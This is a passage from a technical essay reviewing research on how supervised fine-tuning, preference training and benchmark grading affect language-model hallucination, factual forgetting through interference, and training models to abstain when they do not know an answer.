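DPO has a much larger effect. When the preferred biographies contained retrieved facts and the rejected ones came from the model's own memory, the number of false claims rose to 34.9. This training gave the model plenty of negative feedback, but it taught the model to write as if it had a source at hand. When both biographies came from memory and the more factual one was preferred, DPO did better than SFT. Negative feedback reduces guessing only if the model could have produced the preferred answer from memory.

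Lin and colleagues then ran a more realistic test with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 general instructions. With five example biographies in its prompt, the base model made 15.3 correct and 13.5 false claims per biography. After SFT on answers written by people, it made 21.1 correct and 26.8 false claims. After SFT on answers written by the base model instead, it made 19.6 correct and 20.6 false claims.

False claims therefore increased by 13.3 with human answers and by 7.1 with the model's own. More than half of the increase occurred even with the model's own answers, so unknown facts in human answers explain at most part of it. Learning to write fuller answers probably explains another part, since correct claims increased too. Using the model's own answers improved the factuality score on biographies and one other set of factual questions, but the score on a third set was slightly lower (53.3 compared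 with 54.4).

The best SFT recipe trained the model on human answers for instructions that don't call for facts and on its own answers for those that do. The resulting model scored 49.5 on biographies, compared with 44.7 for a model trained only on human answers, and the two followed instructions about equally well.

Preference training for general helpfulness made the model trained on human answers less factual. Its answers became longer, and false claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography. Adding pairs that ranked answers by accuracy recovered some of the loss. The Decoder reports two of Schulman's explanations for why feedback doesn't fully solve the problem. People who rank answers may lack the information to check a claim, and a ranking doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

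### Copying a style without the knowledge

In 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Schulman predicted in his lecture that this would make them hallucinate more, because ChatGPT's answers would contain many facts that the smaller models didn't know. A month later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations people had shared online.

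Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on these conversations did not improve accuracy, which began to fall as the researchers added more data. When asked how one RL algorithm improves on another, a copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong despite sounding authoritative.

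This partly confirms Schulman's prediction. The copies learned to sound knowledgeable without gaining the knowledge, but Natural Questions measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether training made them guess more often. A model that replaces "I don't know" with guesses may even score higher, because some of its guesses will be right. The ratings also show a danger in relying on human feedback to fix the problem, since crowd workers who believe a confident false answer will reward it.

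Training on a narrower task worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and a model trained on these improved substantially on the real test. Because the training set was small compared with the range of facts the test could ask about, the model may have learned mainly to state facts it already had, although it may also have picked up some new ones.

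Imitating one element of style, the length of answers, can lead a model directly to make false claims. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 demonstrations with long, detailed answers. When asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, the model first listed a real paper on general relativity, then added invented works such as "On the Quantum Theory of the Silver Atom".

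The researchers had GPT-4 shorten the demonstrations and trained a second model on the shortened versions. Four experts compared the two models' answers. In 32.5 percent of cases, only the model trained on long answers made up facts to extend its reply. In another 18 percent, only that model got the central facts wrong. These figures probably overstate the benefit of short answers, because none of the five categories the experts had to choose from covered cases where only the model trained on short answers hallucinated. Still, the Einstein list is a plausible example of how guessing starts when a model runs out of facts before it reaches the length it has learned to write.

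### What InstructGPT's figures measure

The best-known evidence against the argument is the InstructGPT hallucination rates that Goldberg's readers disputed. Ouyang and colleagues pooled models of different sizes in the main chart because they had too few ratings to separate them. Their text compares the RL models with GPT-3, including in the often-quoted drop in hallucinations from 41 to 21 percent, so the advantage of SFT over RL has to be read from the charts.

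Whether imitation teaches a model to guess depends more on the task than on the size of the gap between what the writer and the model know. When the prompt supplies a text, the person writing a demonstration sees the same source as the model, and so knows which facts the model has. A careful writer uses only those facts, so SFT should reduce fabrication in these tasks.

The paper also reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that often invite a popular misconception. The model has no source text for these questions. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter versions, which were given a prompt with six example questions and answers.

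| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| RL | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| RL with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT reduced the share of false answers from 71.6 to 48.5 percent, which is evidence against the claim that imitation always makes a model less truthful. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only two percentage points. Almost all the improvement came from answers that avoided false claims by saying little. After RL, most answers were both true and informative.

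This fits Schulman's view that demonstrations don't teach a model when to express uncertainty, but it isn't a direct test, because the RL models also had more training data. The benefit also depended on the version of RL. Among the smallest models, InstructGPT gave true answers 29.7 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the SFT model. TruthfulQA also differs from Schulman's case, where the model has no answer at all, because a model may have read both the misconception and its correction and have to choose between them.

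### Whether SFT can supply the missing fact

Some of Goldberg's readers objected that SFT could teach the model the missing fact. One reader understood Schulman's argument to cover only fine-tuning that changes a small part of the network. If training changes all the parameters, this reader argued, it resembles pretraining, which adds knowledge, and nobody claims that pretraining teaches models to lie. Another reader pointed out that training on the Han Solo question makes "Solo" more likely the next time someone asks, which is what the developer wants.

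They are right about the questions in the training data. But a model that has learned 1,000 new facts from its demonstrations will still face questions about many facts it doesn't know, and the demonstrations have taught it to answer those too. Pretraining is also a doubtful counterexample, because it too raises the probability of facts the model has not yet learned, and the base model in FLAME made 22 false claims per biography before any fine-tuning. SFT may therefore strengthen or preserve a habit of guessing that began in pretraining.

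Ghosh and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, to see what happens to material that a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' answers and looked for training examples on similar subjects that could have supplied them. They found such examples for about 87 percent of 1,000 phrases from fully fine-tuned models, compared with 13.9 percent of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

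For instance, when someone asked a fully fine-tuned model for the longest and shortest words in English, it answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". One training example described a city with that nickname, which hosts the world's largest basketball tournament, and another mentioned the smallest atom. The model had learned text about the largest and smallest things and reused it to answer a question about the length of words.

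The difference between 87 and 13.9 percent is large enough to suggest that full fine-tuning does store new material, as Goldberg's readers expected, but that the model doesn't always use it correctly. The exact percentages are less reliable because the experts inferred the source of a phrase from the similarity between examples, and a keyword from the false phrase appeared in its supposed source only 61.6 percent of the time. The researchers did not retrain the models without the suspected examples to see whether the errors disappeared. The percentages also cover only where false phrases came from, so they don't measure how often the models produced them.

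The base model had information about the longest and shortest words before fine-tuning, so a habit of answering without such information can't by itself explain this mistake.

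## What learning new facts does to facts already known

SFT can make a model get facts wrong that it used to get right. A model that placed Milan in Italy before training may place it in Greece afterward. To study this, researchers first have to establish which facts the model got right before training.

### Sorting facts by repeated testing

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used short questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They put each question to a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded one answer generated by always picking the most probable token and 16 generated with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to place each question in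 one of four categories.

| Category | Top answers | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems accurate, because the model answered at most 3.2 percent of the test questions in that category correctly, whatever training it received afterward.

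### Slow learning and late damage

The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and trained the model on each for up to 50 passes. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on separate test questions typically peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the rest.

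A training set of fixed size that has more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could lower accuracy by itself. So Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. At the best stopping point, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the models trained without unknown examples were clearly more accurate, especially where the original set had contained more unknown examples. Unknown examples therefore did little harm until the model learned them.

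A simple formula fits the test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. For a set with equal numbers of both, the formula gives 40.6 percent once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4 percent once it has learned all of both. Since the model learns unknown facts late, U also reflects other effects of long training, so the comparison with the filtered sets is better evidence of a cause.

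Much of the damage is to facts the model knew best. When trained only on unknown examples, the model answered 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. When it was trained only on highly known examples, the figures were 98.7 and 98.4 percent.

Developers can avoid most of this by stopping early or by filtering out unknown facts. Early stopping is harder when a dataset covers many tasks whose performance peaks at different times. Filtering too strictly can also lower accuracy. Training on "maybe known" facts gave an overall accuracy of 43.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for highly known ones, mainly because the model became better at recalling other facts it knew less securely.

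The damage also spread to types of questions that were not in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are, for example, can make a model worse at naming the founders of organizations. The formula's penalty for unknown facts was smaller for these questions, 3.0 instead of 8.3. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned to give answers without the knowledge to support them.

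### Isolating the effect of new facts

Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) proposed a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They called the losses factual forgetting and counted an answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured forgetting on a separate set of highly known facts that they left out of training. During the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 percent. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78 percent. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed level and ended at 95.8 percent, so fine-tuning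 alone did not cause the loss. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5-7B showed the same pattern, ending at about 85 percent with unknown facts and at least 95 percent without them.

Accuracy fell more for less secure knowledge. In the smallest model, it fell from about 64 to 43 percent on "maybe known" facts. But accuracy on weakly known facts was higher after training on the mixture (about 14 percent) than after training on highly known facts alone (4 or 5 percent). This is another reason not to restrict a dataset to what the model knows best.

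### Three explanations and a test

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the forgetting:

- **A habit of answering.** Training rewards an answer to every question, whether or not the model knows it. Losses should then be similar whatever the new facts are about.
- **Limited capacity.** New facts push out old ones when storage runs short. Losses should grow with the number of new facts and affect all kinds of knowledge.
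- **Interference.** The model represents similar things in overlapping ways, so a change to one fact disturbs its neighbors. Losses should be large only when the new facts resemble the old ones.

To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a randomly chosen real country. Some places had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training procedure were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in each case.

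Training on a million new facts about places with city-like names lowered accuracy on already known places by 39 points. When the new places were named with identifiers instead, accuracy fell by only 0 to 4 points at every scale from 1,000 facts to a million. If the number of new facts or the habit of answering were responsible, the identifiers should have lowered accuracy about as much. Changing the answers from real countries to invented names or identifiers made little difference, so the effect depended on the places' names.

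A second test used 10,000 facts and replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity figures measure how similarly the base model represented the invented places and real cities before this training. A value of 1 means that two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
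|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Complete city-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Together, the two tests strongly support interference in this setting. They also rule out a habit of answering that applies equally to every question, but not one triggered by unfamiliar, city-like names. Identifiers look nothing like the names in the test, so a model could learn to guess whenever it sees an identifier without changing how it responds to "Milan".

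Pairing place names with random countries may also exaggerate the damage that ordinary new facts would do. Real place names contain clues to their countries, and a million random pairings teach the model to ignore these clues, whereas new facts about real towns would often confirm them.

### Why Bergadena can move Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. The network turns each name x into a list of numbers, its key k(x). It also has a list of numbers u(y) for each possible answer y. A table of numbers, W, connects the two, and the score of an answer is

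s(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The model gives the answer with the highest score, so it locates Milan correctly as long as Italy scores higher than every other country.

Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes W, which also serves Milan. One training step changes the score of each answer y for Milan by

η × [u(y) · (u(Greece) − ū)] × [k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)]

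Here η is the step size, and ū is the average of the answers' lists, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer for Bergadena. The first bracket measures how hard the step pushes answer y up or down. The second measures how much the two names overlap, which determines how much of the push reaches Milan.

Suppose that Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan, and that training raises Greece by 3 points relative to Italy for Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.71, Greece gains 2.13 points for Milan and overtakes Italy. With an overlap of 0.45, it gains 1.35 points and Italy stays ahead. The 2 and 3 points are invented, but the overlaps are the two extremes in the table. A moderate difference in similarity can therefore decide whether the model retains a fact.

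With many new facts, pushes toward different countries partly cancel. According to the theory, the risk that the model forgets a fact rises as this ratio falls:

m / (η √(Mr/d))

In this formula, m is the correct answer's original lead, M is the number of new facts, r is their average squared overlap with the old fact, and d is the length of the lists. Learning a hundred times as many new facts has the same effect as shrinking the lead to a tenth. But if the overlap is small enough, even a million new facts do little damage. The formula also fits the heavier losses among "maybe known" facts, because the lead is in the numerator.

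The theory predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much they cause. Its derivation assumes that every new fact has a different answer, which is impossible for a million places in real countries. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the keys of known places drifted by about 0.11 when the model learned city-like names and by 0.05 when it learned identifiers, on a scale where 0 means no change in direction.

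### Two remedies and their price

When developers want a model to learn only a task or a style from the demonstrations, Kaplan and colleagues suggest updating the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and freezing the rest of the network. They recommend self-distillation if the model should also learn the new facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
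|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| SFT on known facts only | None offered | 95.8% |

Freezing parameters works by preventing the model from learning new facts, and it slightly reduces how well the model learns the known examples. Across different choices of which parameters to freeze, models that learned more new facts also lost more old ones. An appendix states that updating all the attention parameters is not enough and that training must be limited to one group of them, but the paper's own results table shows that updating all of them works as well as updating any single group.

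In self-distillation, the model first trains for one pass on known facts, and the researchers save a copy. The model then continues on the full dataset with an extra term in the loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ × difference from the saved copy

The difference is measured between the two models' next-token probabilities, and λ sets its weight. The extra term is meant to preserve the relative probabilities of the alternatives to each demonstrated token. Applying it to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the full vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

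With self-distillation, the drop from peak accuracy shrank to about 2 points. Methods that restrict changes to the parameters did much worse, and the best of them, LoRA, ended at 83.4 percent on held-out facts. Self-distillation requires extra computation for the saved copy, and its settings need some care. A larger λ protects more old facts but slows the learning of new ones. The copy has to be saved after the model has learned the task but before it begins to forget.

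The researchers also tried both remedies on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They measured answer quality by how often a judge model preferred the answers to reference answers, and separately tested recall of facts the base model had known well.

| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | Answers preferred | Known facts correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
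| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues report that standard SFT loses 7.4 points, measured from a peak of 86.9 percent after three passes. Measured from the base model, the loss is only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions, which could be chance. The gap between standard SFT and self-distillation is 5.7 points, or 13 questions. These results suggest that the remedies can help on ordinary instruction data, but the damage there is much smaller than in the experiments with thousands of unknown facts. The differences in preferred answers between SFT and self-distillation are within the variation between runs.

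### Wording, attention and missing practice

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the cause of these hallucinations in how the model processes the question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, who then counted as "known". They then used SFT to train the model on questions about half of the known people and tested it on the other half.

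When Dang and colleagues replaced all the birth-year examples with questions about unknown people, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 54.9 to 25.2 percent. Accuracy on the other three kinds of question fell by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Keeping some known birth years in the training set made the decline much more gradual. They conclude that training on only new facts for one kind of knowledge does more harm than training on a larger number of new facts spread among known ones.

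That may be right, but replacing the known examples also removes practice at recalling birth years. The timing suggests that this lost practice matters. In the earlier experiments, the damage came as the model learned the new facts. Here the training lasted only three passes, and the paper presents 20 passes as the setting in which the model acquires most of the unknown facts.

After training on unknown facts, the model's attention to the person's name weakened, and accuracy fell with it. A penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values reduced the accuracy loss on the affected type of question, which is some evidence that the shift in attention contributes to the errors.

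The damage also spreads between tasks. After training on unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6 percent on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 percent on questions with the same meaning in different words. The change in meaning was modest here. For example, a question about whether someone's birth year is odd is worded like one about whether it is even, and both require knowing the same year.

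The results with invented places and invented people both fit a broader form of interference, in which damage spreads between prompts that the model processes in similar ways. Wording alone can't explain the results with places, because the questions about Bergadena and about random identifiers were identical except for the name. In the study of invented people, the questions varied while the names were all of the same type.

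### Lost facts or lost access

A model that no longer gives an answer may still have the information. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up the last 20 percent of the data. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples together. The known facts concerned different people from the test questions, so they could not have supplied the missing answers and must have made existing knowledge easier to use.

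In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found direct traces of forgotten facts in a model. They taught Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, each through a single sentence in two formats. By the end, the model answered only 1 percent of questions about the first 19 facts correctly. But when it failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69 percent of the log probability it had gained in training.

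With 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, accuracy on the earlier facts was 46 percent. In a further experiment, teaching ten later facts through varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier one by 37.6 points, while varying the earlier fact's own examples had no clear effect. Forgetting therefore also depends on how a developer presents new facts, which did not vary in the comparison of place names. However, the model had only just learned the earlier facts, and knowledge from pretraining may be more robust.

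The same study shows that distillation does not always prevent forgetting. In the versions where a teacher model was given the new fact in its prompt and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions, accuracy on earlier facts was 13 to 31 percent, compared with 46 percent for SFT on varied examples. *MixSD* (2026) reports a better balance between learning and retention than standard SFT when the base model generates its own training answers, partly with expert guidance in its context.

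### What this means for the guessing argument

Kaplan and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that do not reason at length before answering, mostly on questions with answers of a few words. More importantly, their main measure includes only facts the model already knew. Schulman's argument, which the experiments by Kang and colleagues partly support, concerns questions the model could never answer. The same model could give the wrong location for Milan because of interference and invent a location for a town it has no information about because its demonstrations always supplied one.

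Evidence from longer answers supports the concern about guessing. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 human-written conversations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. A checker found support for 36.0 percent of the claims it could judge. Training with an existing method that removes claims from the demonstrations if the base model considers them improbable raised this to 45.1 percent.

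Unsupported claims fell by about a third, from roughly 9,000 to 6,100, while supported claims hardly changed, from 5,061 to 5,043. The model refused only three requests, so refusals don't explain the fall. If forgetting had been the main problem, removing unknown claims should also have brought back many correct ones. It looks more like the model guessed less, although it may also have recovered some facts and left out others.

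Becker and colleagues then tested the base model's knowledge of each claim more thoroughly, with five questions and two answers to each, and removed the roughly one-fifth of factual claims that it could not recall consistently. This raised the share of supported claims to 56.2 percent, but the fine-tuned model now refused 252 of the 500 requests and made only 2,561 supported claims. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made things up. Some refusals may have come directly from the new demonstrations, since the model that rewrote those demonstrations could substitute a refusal when too little of an answer remained.

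## Teaching a model to say it does not know

Demonstrations that contain only facts the model knows still don't show it when to say "I don't know" or decline to answer. To teach this, developers can write demonstrations that say "I don't know", or use RL and score admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer.

### Why true training data is not enough

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, a model trained only on true statements will still make some false ones. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

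The proof compares writing with judging. A model that writes only valid answers must in effect tell valid answers from invalid ones, so writing is at least as hard as judging. To measure judging, the researchers define a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are errors, picked at random from all plausible ones. The language model serves as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

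errors in the model's own text ≥ 2 × (test items misjudged) − V/E − δ

Both error rates are fractions between 0 and 1, and V is the number of valid statements. For the statements that the judge accepts, the last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their share of the training distribution.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the text a model has read, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The true date makes up half the test, so the judge misjudges half the items. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, on the share of birthdays the model states for this person that are wrong. The actual share is 364/365,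 which is also 99.7 percent.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgment. When the judge wrongly accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice its 1/(2E) share of the test. The judge can also wrongly reject true statements. If δ is small, the model gives rejected statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The few valid statements among them account for only a little of that total, at most 1/E each, and the rest goes to errors.

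A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output looks nothing like training text in which people state dates. Its δ is therefore 1, which pushes the bound below zero, so the theorem allows it to be free of errors. Pretraining discourages this behavior. If the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, so training tends to bring δ close to zero. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. A model can match its training text in this way without being able to identify which of its answers are right.

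### Facts that appear only once

The birthday example assumes that the fact is missing. To estimate how many facts are missing, Kalai and colleagues adapt a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the facts in a large sample of text appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next fact will be missing from the sample is also about 20 percent. The model may well have memorized the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how much it has never seen.

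This applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. For these, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that appear only once, N is the number of training examples, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The researchers summarize this by saying that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 percent wrong. The summary is accurate only for large datasets. With s at 20 percent, 364 wrong dates and δ at zero, the minimum error rate is 7.7 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for 100 million.

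For country capitals, which appear many times in any large body of text, the lower bound on errors disappears, and models rarely get them wrong. But language models are still notorious for inventing references, even though few titles should appear only once, since authors publicize their books and articles widely. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Missing facts also don't explain mistakes in counting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the company's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and counted one.

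The theorem's lower bound on hallucination holds however many "I don't know" answers the training text contains, because those answers reflect what the writer did not know. For example, a biographer's statement that nobody recorded a painter's birthday doesn't help a model identify which other birthdays it has failed to learn.

### From pretraining to demonstrations

Kalai and colleagues apply the theorem to pretraining, but the proof covers any model and any error-free set of questions and answers. The 2025 version compares its idealized dialogues to those used in distillation, where one model learns from another's answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. So even when every demonstration is true, SFT trains a model to answer about as often as the demonstrators do, whether or not it knows the answer. This supports the argument that imitation teaches guessing, but it doesn't show how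 much SFT adds to the guessing a base model already does.

The result applies less strongly to SFT, because a model that overfits a small set of demonstrations, as InstructGPT's SFT models did, is not guaranteed to have a small δ. The lower bound on the error rate for one-off facts also assumes that each fact has a single wording, that correct answers are random and independent of one another, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training data. The researchers expect higher error rates when the training data contain mistakes or users ask a different mix of questions.

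The same theorem shows how demonstrations could avoid the problem. A question whose training answer is "I don't know" doesn't count toward s, so it adds nothing to the floor. If the demonstrations answer "I don't know" to exactly the questions the model cannot answer, the model can imitate them faithfully without inventing anything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, makes the general point that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

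### The price of a wrong answer

The second half of the argument is about what happens after pretraining. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model that is only 1 percent sure still gains by guessing. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined. In the exception, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so WildBench may also favor guessing.

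A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −c. A model with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) points if it answers. This is more than zero when

p > c/(1 + c)

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, so guessing is always better than abstaining. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50 percent, 3 gives 75 percent, and 9 gives 90 percent. (The 2025 version mistakenly pairs 75 percent with a penalty of 2, which is corrected in the *Nature* version.) According to Kalai and colleagues, the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a penalty of 1. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

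They compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also stated that only correct answers would earn credit and invited a best guess. The last column applies a penalty of 1 to the published rates.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
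| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. When both are told to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer about 62 more questions in every 100, but it got only about six more right. If its other answers stayed the same, 9 percent of these extra guesses were correct, so abstaining on them would have scored better under any penalty above about a tenth of a point per wrong answer.

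These figures show that ranking models by accuracy can place one that guesses above a more careful one. They are weaker evidence that benchmarks are the reason hallucinations persist, because that depends on how developers respond to rankings. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it had lower accuracy than o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use.

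The SFT loss has no counterpart to c, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a demonstration gives a birthday as March 7 and the model assigns that date a probability of 1 percent. The loss is 4.61 whether the other 99 percent is on "I don't know" or on false dates. If a correct date scored 1 point, "I don't know" scored 0 and a false date scored −3, the model would average 0.01 points in the first case and −2.96 in the second.

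A developer can still account for the penalty for wrong answers when choosing demonstrations, by testing the model on each question first and writing an answer only where the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With a penalty of 3 and 12 trial answers per question, the demonstration would give the true answer if at least ten trials were right, and otherwise say "I don't know".

### Labeling what a model does not know

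*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple version of this procedure, which *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) explains in two stages. The developer first asks the model the training questions and finds those it answers incorrectly. The developer then builds an SFT dataset with the true answers for questions the model can answer and a target such as "I don't know" for the rest. Training on this dataset is ordinary imitation, without a grader or rejected answers, and information about the model's mistakes enters through the labels.

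The experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. On unanswerable questions, the version with "I don't know" targets, called R-Tuning-R, refused very often, while the base models and models with other fine-tuning rarely did. Larger models were more accurate on the questions they answered.

That is good evidence that SFT can teach a model to decline questions without marking any answer as bad, but weaker evidence that the model has learned which questions it can answer. The wording of an unanswerable question often reveals that it has no answer, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of such questions. Accuracy on the questions a model does answer is better evidence, but only alongside the number it declined. Kang's control experiment adds some support. A model trained with "I don't know" labels placed at random learned nothing about when to abstain,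 so the match between the labels and the model's own knowledge appears to matter.

The main version of R-Tuning instead keeps the true answer even where the model failed, so that no true answer is wasted, and adds an expression of uncertainty. The model therefore still trains on writing answers it did not know, much as Enkhbayar's model trained on writing insecure code along with the warnings. A reader is better off with a guess marked as uncertain than with a confident one. But if the model gradually learns the new answers, it may also lose some of the facts it knew before, as in the experiments by Gekhman and Kaplan. Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know" avoids this risk.

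If the first stage tests each question only once, the labels also imply a particular penalty for wrong answers. Suppose the model has a 60 percent chance of being right on each of many similar questions. About 60 percent of them will keep their answers in the training data, and the rest will be labeled "I don't know". A model that learns these proportions and always gives its most likely kind of reply will answer every such question. It will abstain only when its chance of being right is below 50 percent, which is the right policy if a wrong answer loses 1 point. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model will lose an average of 0.6 points on each question where it has a 60 percent chance. Testing each question several times lets the developer choose a different threshold, but the dataset will still have only one threshold unless the prompts state different penalties.

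### Labels that fit only one model

Unlike an ordinary demonstration, an "I don't know" response is correct only for a model that doesn't know the answer. These labels therefore apply only to the model that was tested, as it was at the time. Training can then make the model forget old facts as it learns new ones, or improve its recall of facts it knew only weakly. As a result, some answers labeled as known will be guesses, and some abstentions will be unnecessary.

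Giving the model a search tool also changes which questions it should be trained to decline. A model that learned to decline a question when answering from memory should answer it once the retrieved text contains the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* adapts abstention training to this case by putting retrieved passages into the training prompts. It sorts questions into four knowledge states and sets a refusal as the target when the model's own knowledge and the retrieved text together don't provide the answer.

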